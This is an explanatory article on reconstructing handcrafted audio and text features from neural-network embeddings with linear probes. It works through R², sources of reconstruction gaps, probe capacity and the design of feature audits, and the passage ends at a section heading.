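# Reconstructing handcrafted features from learned embeddings: what the gaps show about what a model does not represent

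## Embeddings, handcrafted features and the regression between them

Feature reconstruction tests what a neural network's internal representation of its input contains. A researcher collects the vectors that a trained network produces for a set of sounds, images or texts. The researcher then fits a small regression model to predict from those vectors a quantity that people can measure directly, such as the loudness of a recording, the area of a cell or the number of commas in a text. If the regression predicts the quantity well for new examples, the vectors encode it. If the regression fails, researchers often say the network has a blind spot.

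Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond task performance*, ran this test on six networks that biologists use to analyse recorded sound, mostly from animals. Loudness was the easiest property to recover, with a score of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fundamental frequency, the physical counterpart of pitch, was the hardest, at 0.33. Whether this low score reflects a limitation of the networks depends on how it was produced.

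### Encoders and embeddings

An encoder is a trained network that turns an input into one or more vectors, called the input's embedding. The network is made of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Any layer's output can serve as an embedding, so a claim about "the embedding" is incomplete unless it names the layer. Nolasco and colleagues used the last layer's output.

Most encoders produce more than one vector per input. The speech encoder wav2vec2.0, for example, produces a vector of 768 numbers for each short stretch of audio, so longer recordings yield more vectors. Shah and Chen (2021), in *What all do audio transformer models hear?*, averaged these vectors over time to get a single vector of 768 numbers per recording. Combining many vectors into one is called pooling. Averaging is the usual choice, though some researchers keep only the last vector, or the largest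 value in each coordinate. Averaging over time discards the order of events, except where the encoder has already represented that order within the individual vectors.

Engineers like embeddings because they can train an encoder once, on a very large collection, and reuse it for tasks with few labelled examples. But embeddings are hard to interpret because their individual coordinates have no names or units.

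### Handcrafted features

A handcrafted feature is a measurement computed from the input by a human-designed formula. *Texture Selection for Automatic Music Genre Classification* (2019) describes such features as based on specialist knowledge and uses 26 of them for music, each with a stated meaning such as brightness or noisiness.

The zero-crossing rate measures how often a sound wave changes sign. For a signal with samples $x_1, \dots, x_T$, *Audio Processing using Pattern Recognition for Music Genre Classification* (2024) defines it as

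$$\mathrm{ZCR} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}(x_t\, x_{t+1} < 0),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if two neighbouring samples have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. The result is the share of neighbouring pairs that cross zero. Hissing sounds score high and low hums score low.

The spectral centroid is the centre of mass of a sound's spectrum. librosa, a software library for audio analysis, computes it for each short frame $t$ as

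$$\mathrm{centroid}[t] = \frac{\sum_k S[k,t]\, f[k]}{\sum_j S[j,t]},$$

where $S[k,t]$ is the magnitude of the sound at frequency $f[k]$. A frame with magnitude 3 at 200 Hz and magnitude 1 at 1,000 Hz has its centroid at (600 + 1,000) / 4 = 400 Hz. Listeners hear a higher centroid as a brighter sound.

A feature family is a group of features that measure the same kind of property. Nolasco and colleagues used a standard speech set of 88 features in seven families, including ten features for fundamental frequency and eleven for loudness.

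Knowing whether an embedding contains such measurements helps people choose an encoder, because different tasks depend on different properties of the input. In the recordings Nolasco and colleagues studied, fundamental frequency was important for distinguishing between bird species and between individual dogs, while loudness mattered more for mosquitoes and bats. A biologist choosing an encoder for birds would want to know whether its embeddings preserve pitch, which can't be determined from a benchmark score on some other task. Shah and Chen add that people who build on an encoder need to check it for flaws and biases, which is difficult when nobody knows what information its vectors contain.

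### One reconstruction by hand

This example uses eight invented sound clips of eleven samples each. Clip 3 consists of the samples 3, 1, −2, −4, −1, 2, 5, 2, −3, −2, 1. The sign changes in four of its ten neighbouring pairs, so its zero-crossing rate is 0.4. The table below gives the target values for the other clips, calculated the same way.

Next, each clip goes through a "frozen" encoder, meaning its weights don't change during the test. This toy encoder outputs only two numbers per clip, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The regression is fitted on clips 1 to 4, and clips 5 to 8 are held out until the end.

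| Clip | Role | Embedding ($h_1$, $h_2$) | True rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fitting | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | fitting | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | fitting | (−1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | fitting | (−1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 5 | held out | (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 6 | held out | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 7 | held out | (−0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| 8 | held out | (−1.5, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0.20 |

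The small model that predicts a feature from frozen embeddings is a probe. A linear probe predicts the feature as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant, and the usual way to find the weights is ridge regression. Put the fitting embeddings in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target values, minus their mean, in a vector $y$. Ridge regression chooses the weights

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

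The first term is the squared error on the fitting examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The four fitting clips have a mean rate of 0.5, so $y$ = (0.4, 0, −0.1, −0.3). Multiplying out, $X^\top X$ is 4 times the identity matrix and $X^\top y$ is (0.8, 0.6). With $\lambda = 1$ the weights are 0.8/5 = 0.16 and 0.6/5 = 0.12, and the finished probe is

$$\hat y = 0.5 + 0.16\,h_1 + 0.12\,h_2 .$$

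For clip 5 it gives 0.5 + 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.72, against a true value of 0.8.

The score is R², computed on the held-out clips only:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{probe}}}{E_{\text{mean}}} .$$

The numerator, $E_{\text{probe}}$, is the sum of the probe's squared errors, 0.0064 + 0.0016 + 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0184. The denominator, $E_{\text{mean}}$, is the same sum for a baseline that always predicts the mean, 0.5, without using the embedding, which is 0.14. So R² is 1 − 0.0184/0.14, or about 0.87. The reconstruction gap is 1 − R², here about 0.13.

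An R² of 1 means that every held-out prediction is exact. An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than the constant guess, and a negative R² means it does worse. A probe can score below 0 even when it has picked up real information about the feature. If its predictions for clips 5 to 8 were all exactly 0.2 too high, it would rank the four clips perfectly and still score −0.14, because R² counts errors of level and scale as well as errors of ranking. Such negative scores occur when the held-out examples differ systematically from the fitting ones.

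R² can also be read as the share of a target's variance that some information accounts for. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) writes the best score attainable from information $O$ about a target $T$ as $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]/\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Garg argues more broadly that a raw score has no fixed meaning, since an R² of 0.6 may reflect only information contained in very simple properties of the input.

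The penalty term improves held-out prediction even in this small example. With $\lambda = 0$, which is ordinary least squares, the weights grow to 0.2 and 0.15, the fit to clips 1 to 4 improves, and the held-out R² drops to 0.76. Most of the drop comes from clip 8, whose embedding lies outside the range of the fitting clips, so the larger weights overshoot. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a linear probe with that many weights can memorise much of its fitting data. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemical models, therefore treats ridge regression as the more stable choice for prediction and keeps ordinary regression for cases where the fitted direction is used to steer a model. Researchers normally choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the fitting set.

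The study of animal sounds followed the same steps and differed only in size. Nolasco and colleagues used 34,054 recordings, embeddings of 768 to 1,280 numbers and 88 target features. They scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the data in turn.

### From class labels to measurements

The probe entered deep learning as a classifier. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image-recognition network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error in predicting the image's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block. Since a layer can't contain more information about the class than it receives from earlier layers, the falling error shows that the information becomes easier for a linear model to extract. Alain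 and Bengio illustrated this distinction by printing a photograph of a lion beside the same kind of data written as hexadecimal code. The code contains no less information, but a person couldn't quickly recognize a lion in it.

Researchers studying sentences developed a similar test the same year. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its embedding. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended the list to ten tasks, including sentence length, verb tense and the depth of the grammatical tree, and also tested untrained encoders with random weights. Although sentence length is a number, both groups divided it into bins (eight in the first study, six in the second) and scored the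 classifiers on picking the right bin.

Studies moved to predicting the number itself at different times. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted hundreds of numeric facts about countries, including latitude and GDP, from word vectors, and compared the results with always guessing the mean. Shah and Chen defined probing as regression, with targets that included the zero-crossing rate, the spectral centroid and mean pitch. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, then applied ridge regression to large language models and measured held-out R². They noted that earlier evidence for linear representations had almost always concerned binary or categorical features. From the largest Llama-2 model, they recovered the latitude and longitude of places around the world with an R² of 0.91. For places in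 New York City the R² was only 0.36, which they had expected because most of those places are obscure. It is in dispute how much of the high score is due to the language model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the same world places by averaging fixed word vectors, without any network processing the names.

Regression made it possible to test dozens of handcrafted features with the same probe and rank the feature families by score. A formula can compute a feature's value directly from any input, whereas a class label usually needs a human annotator or a parser. Claims about a model's blind spots start from the lowest-scoring families.

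### What "blind spot" can mean

Adi and colleagues stated the premise that makes a failed probe informative: if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the embedding, the property is not encoded there, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". This raises three separate questions: whether the embedding encodes the property at all, whether it encodes it in a useful way, and what the network does with the information afterwards.

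The strongest claim is that the encoder has a true blind spot, meaning that its embeddings do not contain the information. If an encoder's first step replaced every sample of a sound with its absolute value, Clip 3 above and a copy with all the minus signs removed would have identical embeddings. No probe could tell them apart, although one has a zero-crossing rate of 0.4 and the other of 0. An audit could still return an R² somewhat above 0 if the crossing rate in the recordings used correlated with something the encoder does keep, such as loudness.

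A weaker claim is that the information is present but not linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe cannot recover it. Suppose another feature is high for clips 1 and 4 and equally low for clips 2 and 3, so that it exactly follows the product $h_1 h_2$. Each coordinate is high equally often when the feature is high and when it is low, so ridge regression gives both coordinates a weight of zero and the probe predicts the mean for every clip. A probe that could multiply the two coordinates would recover the feature perfectly.

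This happens in trained networks too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A stone's colour depends jointly on whose it is and whose turn it is, which is the product structure of the toy example. The first result alone would have looked like a gap in what the network represents about the board.

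The remaining claim is that the information is present but the model does not use it. A classifier on top of the toy encoder might base its decision on $3h_1 - 4h_2$. The probe's weights, 0.16 and 0.12, point in the direction (4, 3), and moving an embedding in that direction changes $3h_1 - 4h_2$ by 12 − 12 = 0. The probe therefore predicts the zero-crossing rate with an R² of 0.87 from a part of the embedding that has no effect on the decision. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation, the path from input to embedding, from representation use, the path from embedding to output. A probe gives evidence only about the first. Gurnee and Tegmark attach the same caution to their maps, and Nolasco and colleagues to their rankings.

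These three claims need different evidence, and a low R² alone establishes none of them. Wrong target values can also produce a low R², even when all three claims are false. Nolasco and colleagues raise this possibility for their own worst result. The software that measures fundamental frequency was designed for human speech and may fail on animal calls, in which case the probe was trained to predict noise. "Apparent blind spot" is the neutral name for a feature family that an audit reconstructs poorly, whatever the cause.

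## Theory: what a reconstruction score can and cannot show

Nolasco and colleagues found an average R² of 0.33 for fundamental frequency, so their probes left two thirds of that feature's variance unexplained. Unexplained variance can come from errors in the software that measures the feature, information lost in the encoder, limits on the type of function the probe can compute, or poor fitting of the probe. Only information lost in the encoder is missing from the model's representation, and R² does not distinguish this loss from the other causes.

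### Four sources of a gap

Here $q$ is the property itself, such as the rate at which a barking dog's vocal folds vibrate, and $y$ is the value the measuring software returns. The embedding is $h$, the fitted probe is $\hat f$, and $f^*$ is the best function of the type the probe can compute, such as the best weighted sum. Over a large held-out set, the gap $1 - R^2$ is the sum of four parts, each divided by the variance of $y$.

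| Part of the gap | Expression, before dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ | It is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor error | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid h, q)]$ | the embedding and the true property together determine the software's output |
| Discarded information | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid h, q] \mid h)]$ | knowing the true property would not improve a prediction made from the embedding |
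| Probe mismatch | $\mathbb{E}[(\mathbb{E}[y \mid h] - f^*(h))^2]$ | the best prediction from the embedding is a function the probe can compute |
| Fitting error | $\mathbb{E}[(y - \hat f(h))^2] - \mathbb{E}[(y - f^*(h))^2]$ | the fitted probe is as good as any of its type |

Extractor error is the variation in the software's output $y$ that remains unexplained even when both the embedding and the true property are known. Discarded information is the variation that the embedding leaves unexplained but the true property would explain. This second part measures a true blind spot, but an audit can detect it only through $y$. If a pitch tracker returned pure noise, the discarded-information term would be zero however much pitch information the encoder had thrown away, and the whole gap would count as extractor error.

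The sum rests on a standard identity, which *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies to probes of language models. The expected squared error of any function of $h$ equals the variance of $y$ that $h$ does not explain, plus the expected squared distance between that function and the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$. No choice of probe or training method can reduce the unexplained variance. It consists of discarded information, which knowing $q$ would remove, and extractor error, which would remain.

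Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, divided probe error differently. They studied image classification and attributed the error to four sources: the limits of the network's architecture, the "usability" of the representation, the finite data for fitting the probe, and the finite data for training the encoder. Their main analysis assumes perfect labels, so it has no counterpart to extractor error. Their usability error measures how far the encoder falls short for a given type of probe, whatever the reason, so it combines discarded information with probe mismatch.

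In their results for 169 image encoders, the largest source of error was usability in older encoders and the probe's finite training data in recent ones. One encoder beat another by 76% to 74% when the probe was trained on all the labelled images, but lost by 37% to 63% when it was trained on three per class. Changing the amount of data used to fit the probe can therefore reverse a ranking of encoders, even though the embeddings stay the same.

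### Worked examples in which the encoder discards nothing

Suppose the true pitch in a set of recordings has a variance of 900 Hz², and a pitch tracker adds independent error with the same variance. The tracker's output then has a variance of 1,800 Hz². If an embedding encodes the true pitch perfectly, a probe can predict the pitch but not the error, so its mean squared error is at least 900 Hz² and its R² is at most 1 − 900/1,800 = 0.5. If independent error made up two-thirds of the output's variance, the highest possible R² would be about 0.33.

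The score can also be 0.5 with a perfect tracker, if the encoder keeps only one of two independent, equally variable components of the feature. Unlike the other encoder, this one has a blind spot.

In practice a tracker's errors are rarely independent of the recording. The tracker is a program, so it makes the same mistake every time it runs on the same recording, and an embedding that retains enough of the recording could predict that mistake. R² could then rise above 0.5, but the increase would come from predicting the tracker's errors rather than pitch. This is why extractor error includes only the error that the embedding does not reproduce.

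Probe mismatch can produce an even lower score. Let the embedding be a single number $h$ with a standard normal distribution, and let the feature be $y = h^2$. The covariance of $h$ and $h^2$ is $\mathbb{E}[h^3] = 0$, because positive and negative values cancel. The best linear probe therefore predicts the mean of $y$ every time and scores 0, while a quadratic probe scores 1.

This result depends on the data as well as the encoder. If $h$ had a mean of 2 instead of 0, with the same variance, the best linear probe would score 16/18, or about 0.89, because $h^2$ mostly rises with $h$ when most values of $h$ are positive. For similar reasons, Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

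Trained networks do use nonlinear codes. Lee and colleagues list language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, a linear probe for the day's number, from 1 to 7, can score at most about 0.66. A linear probe could recover both circle coordinates exactly, so choosing a different target may be part of the remedy.

A nonlinear relation can also be nearly harmless. Suppose the embedding encodes the logarithm of frequency perfectly, while the target is frequency in hertz, and the log-frequencies are spread evenly over one decade, say from 100 to 1,000 Hz. Let $u$ be the position within the decade, uniform between 0 and 1, so that frequency is $100 \times 10^u$. The best linear probe scores

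$$R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u, 10^u)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(u)\,\mathrm{Var}(10^u)} \approx \frac{0.691^2}{0.0833 \times 6.22} \approx 0.92.$$

Using the wrong scale lowers the score by only 0.08, because a straight line follows a rising curve fairly well. Over a range of two decades, the score would be about 0.76. Units alone therefore can't explain a frequency feature that scores near zero on data like these.

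The scale of a coordinate alone can cause fitting error. With a ridge penalty of 1, the probe on the toy encoder's two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, reached a held-out R² of 0.87. Dividing $h_2$ by ten preserves its information, but the probe then needs a weight ten times larger to use it in the same way, and the penalty discourages large weights. The effective weight on the original $h_2$ falls from 0.12 to about 0.006, and R² drops to 0.81. Any audit that uses ridge regression without rescaling therefore puts features that the encoder represents in low-variance directions at a disadvantage.

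### What an encoder can lose

Information theory limits what any encoder can contain. The mutual information between a target $T$ and a representation $R$ is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where the entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. The data-processing inequality states that for any function $c$,

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

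Computing on $R$ can lose information about $T$ but never add any. An embedding is a function of the input, so it can't contain more information about a feature than the input does. A handcrafted feature is also a function of the input, so the input determines it completely.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that the inequality becomes an equality when the encoder is invertible. They considered BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, and assumed that no two different sentences yield the same vectors. The assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and the vectors lie in a continuous space. Under it, BERT has an inverse. Writing $S$ for the sentence,

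$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S),$$

so every term is equal. The embeddings contain exactly as much about grammar, or anything else, as the sentence itself. Asking whether the information is present then has the same answer for every property, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract it.

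In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. They showed that with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two with the same vector. Their inversion algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, though it used the vectors at every position rather than only the last. They conclude that if a probe fails on such a model, missing information is not the reason.

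The theorem covers untrained networks too, so mutual information cannot reveal what training contributed. It also has limits that matter for feature audits:

- It concerns text, which consists of discrete symbols. Nikolaou and colleagues leave music and vision transformers as an open problem, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that even language models are invertible only on a restricted set of inputs.
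- It concerns the last token's vector, whereas many audits average over time or over patches. Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second is 160,000 numbers, and no continuous function can compress all such signals into 768 numbers without sending some different signals to the same embedding. Natural recordings occupy only a small part of that space, so an encoder might still keep them apart, but nothing guarantees it.
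- Distinct vectors can be extremely close. In the first layer of one Llama model, the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions, but its worst-case measure of separation could shrink substantially with longer contexts and with heavy rounding of the model's weights.

An encoder of sound or images may therefore well lose a feature entirely, especially after pooling. If a probe fails to recover the number of commas from a language model's full set of vectors, the information is almost certainly present but hard to extract.

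### Usable information, and where R² comes from

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the difficulty of extraction into the definition of information. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer is able to use. A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the target $y$. It can also make a prediction with no input, $f[\varnothing]$. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set achieves:

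$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[x](y)], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}[-\log f[\varnothing](y)].$$

The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the drop in uncertainty that the input brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. R² appears when the observer can use only linear functions. Let each predictor return a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function $\phi(x)$ and whose variance is fixed at ½. The surprise at an outcome is then its squared error plus a constant,

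$$-\log f[x](y) = (y - \phi(x))^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi .$$

Without the input, the best prediction is the mean of $y$, and the average squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. With the input, it is the error of the best linear regression. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = \mathrm{Var}(y) - \min_{\phi} \mathbb{E}[(y - \phi(x))^2] = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

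Ignoring fitting error, a linear probe's R² is therefore the share of a feature's variance that a linear observer can use. In the example with $y = h^2$, $y$ has variance 2, and the embedding holds 0 units of usable information for a linear observer and 2 for a quadratic one.

Computation can increase usable information, although the data-processing inequality says it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no Shannon information but makes the message far easier to use for prediction. Encoders can make handcrafted features easier to predict in the same way. For example, a waveform fully determines its zero-crossing rate, and the rate stays the same when every sample changes sign. If recordings and their sign-flipped copies are equally common, the rate is therefore uncorrelated with each sample, and a linear probe on the raw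 waveform scores 0. If an encoder counts the crossings, a linear probe on its output scores 1.

Restricting the set of predictors also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but Xu and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors with bounded weights and bounded data, the error in estimating $\mathcal{V}$-information shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. A richer set of predictors reduces probe mismatch but generally needs more data to keep fitting error low.

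### How powerful should a probe be?

A stronger probe may recover information that a linear probe misses, but it may also learn the task itself, in which case its score reveals little about the encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

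| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so Hewitt and Liang inferred that its small advantage may come from extra capacity to memorise. The control also complicated their comparison of ELMo's layers, because accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but a linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may score well because the word's identity is easier to read from it.

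Pimentel and colleagues rejected the premise. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H_q$ is the probe's average surprise on the task. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue that researchers should use the best one they can train. In their view, learning the task and finding the information in the representation are the same thing. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

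Pimentel and colleagues degraded the representation instead of the labels. They compared BERT with fixed word vectors that ignore context, and estimated how much more information BERT provides. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total entropy. Perfect probes could not produce a negative difference, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of fitting probes on finite data. This fitting error remained even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best.

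The two kinds of control may differ less than the argument suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that randomising the targets and randomising the representations are equivalent for choosing a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's contribution. Its method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% on random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the probe was selective.

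Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the strong probe and measured how much effort its accuracy costs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block without any model. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit on everything sent so far and repeat. For $K$ classes and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the first of which holds $n_1$ examples, the total length is

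$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{k \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_k \mid h_k)},$$

where $h_k$ and $y_k$ are the embedding and label of example $k$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe fitted on all the blocks before $B_j$. An embedding that makes the labels easy to learn gives good predictions early, and so a short code. In ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. The corresponding online codes took 96 and 515 kilobits. Accuracy made the tasks look similar, while the code lengths differed more than fivefold.

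Code length can also be used for handcrafted features. If the probe predicts a normal distribution with fixed variance, each block of examples adds its squared error to the code length, up to scaling and a constant. The code length therefore summarises how fast the probe's error falls as it sees more examples. It can differ greatly between two encoders with the same final R².

Memorisation is a smaller risk for continuous features than for word labels. A probe can predict randomly assigned word tags by memorising them, because the same words recur in the test set. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) prevents this for numeric targets, such as the frequency of word sequences, by ensuring that no sequence occurs in both the fitting and test sets. A probe also cannot memorise the feature values of a recording that appears only in the test set,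 but it can use what it memorised about an animal or speaker that appears in both sets.

The larger danger is that a strong probe computes the feature itself. A deep network could learn to count zero crossings from the raw waveform, so its success on an embedding might show only that the encoder had left the waveform roughly intact. Limiting the probe's size doesn't fully prevent this. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) proves that a probe with few parameters can't memorise a large set of random labels, but a small network can still implement a short formula such as the zero-crossing rate.

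Researchers still favour linear probes, with some unease. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses them because a nonlinear probe might solve the task on its own, though in preliminary tests nonlinear probes raised the scores without changing the conclusions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a principle for choosing a middle ground. A network's coordinates are partly arbitrary, so a suitable family of probes should stay the same under coordinate changes that preserve the network's computation. The families of linear and quadratic functions both meet this condition for invertible linear changes.

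The right probe capacity depends on the claim. To show that an encoder discarded a feature, a researcher needs the strongest probe available, because probe mismatch has to be close to zero. A linear probe fitted on a few hundred labelled recordings is the relevant test of whether a biologist with that much data could use the feature.

### Success and failure as evidence

None of the four parts of the gap can be negative, so information the encoder discarded accounts for at most $1 - R^2$ of a feature's variance. This limit is tight only when the score is high. An R² of 0.95 means a loss of at most 5%, apart from sampling error in the held-out set, while an R² of 0.33 is compatible with any loss from 0 to 67%.

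One successful probe is enough to show that a feature can be recovered from an embedding. Showing that the feature is absent would require ruling out every possible function that might recover it, and a failed probe tests only one type of function. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence, which shows only that a linear probe cannot decode the property at the chosen layer.

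A high reconstruction score applies only to the measured values in the data tested, so it may reflect a correlated property or artifacts of the software that measured the feature. It also doesn't show that inputs with similar feature values lie close together in the embedding, because a probe can find the relevant direction even when other directions account for most of the distance between vectors. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found that fifteen descriptors of a small network predicted how it would respond to a disturbance in training. When Truong used the same descriptors to pair networks that would respond alike, their advantage over simpler measurements was 16.1%, and 30% of placebo runs did at least as well. Similarly, a biologist who clusters recordings by their embeddings can't assume that the clusters will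 follow pitch just because a probe recovers it.

A failed reconstruction is more informative when researchers can rule out other causes of the gap. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) examined Cloe, a language model converted to use only three weight values. A linear probe for the answers to multiple-choice exam questions reached 26.19% on Cloe, where chance is 25%, and 43.76% on the original model. Both models had the same questions and labels, so errors in these can't explain the difference. In a test on artificial embeddings, the probe also recovered every answer when the answers were linearly encoded. The paper concludes that the specialist information is "substantially absent" from Cloe.

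The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the artificial embeddings contained either a linear code or no signal and so could not show how the probe would respond to a nonlinear code. A linear probe's score also depends jointly on the geometry of the embedding, the share of inputs that carry the signal, and the number of examples, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) shows. The comparison is good evidence that Cloe's answers became harder to read linearly, but only suggestive evidence that the conversion erased them.

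## How a reconstruction audit is designed

An audit of handcrafted features needs comparisons like the one between Cloe and its original model. Its results also depend on earlier choices about features, data, layers and scaling, any of which can change an R² as much as switching encoders does.

### Features, data and splits

The feature list determines which gaps an audit can find. Nolasco and colleagues used a standard set designed for speech, while *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) used 128 text patterns. A standard list keeps researchers from picking features that suit a conclusion, but its formulas may fail on new kinds of data. Researchers can check the formulas before probing by running the feature-extraction software on inputs whose correct feature values they know.

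Each feature must also vary enough in the data, because R² is 1 minus the probe's mean squared error divided by the feature's variance. It is undefined for a feature that never varies. Suppose a probe's root-mean-square error for pitch is 20 Hz. If pitch has a standard deviation of 100 Hz across the recordings, R² is 1 − 400/10,000 = 0.96. If the standard deviation is 25 Hz, the same error gives an R² of 1 − 400/625 = 0.36.

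Researchers can create the variation themselves. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) studied an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions. They set each recording to a loudness drawn uniformly from a 30-decibel range. In separate copies, they added up to two seconds of artificial reverberation, then restored the original level so that a probe couldn't infer reverberation from loudness. The resulting scores apply to the altered recordings and could be lower for natural recordings with a narrower range.

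The next step is to split the data so that related examples don't appear in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, a probe could identify a dog and predict its usual pitch. Martel and colleagues therefore kept each song, speaker or instrument in one set. Nolasco and colleagues balanced their folds by dataset, which doesn't keep each animal's recordings in one fold, and their 414 dog recordings came from only ten dogs.

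How the data are split into fitting and held-out sets can reverse a comparison. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, predicted the drug-likeness of molecules from a network's embeddings and from standard chemical descriptors. With a random split, the descriptors' R² was 0.612, which was 0.026 higher than the embeddings'. When no held-out molecule shared its core structure with a molecule used for fitting, the descriptors' R² fell to 0.568 while the embeddings' barely changed, leaving the embeddings 0.019 higher.

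### Layers, scaling and probes

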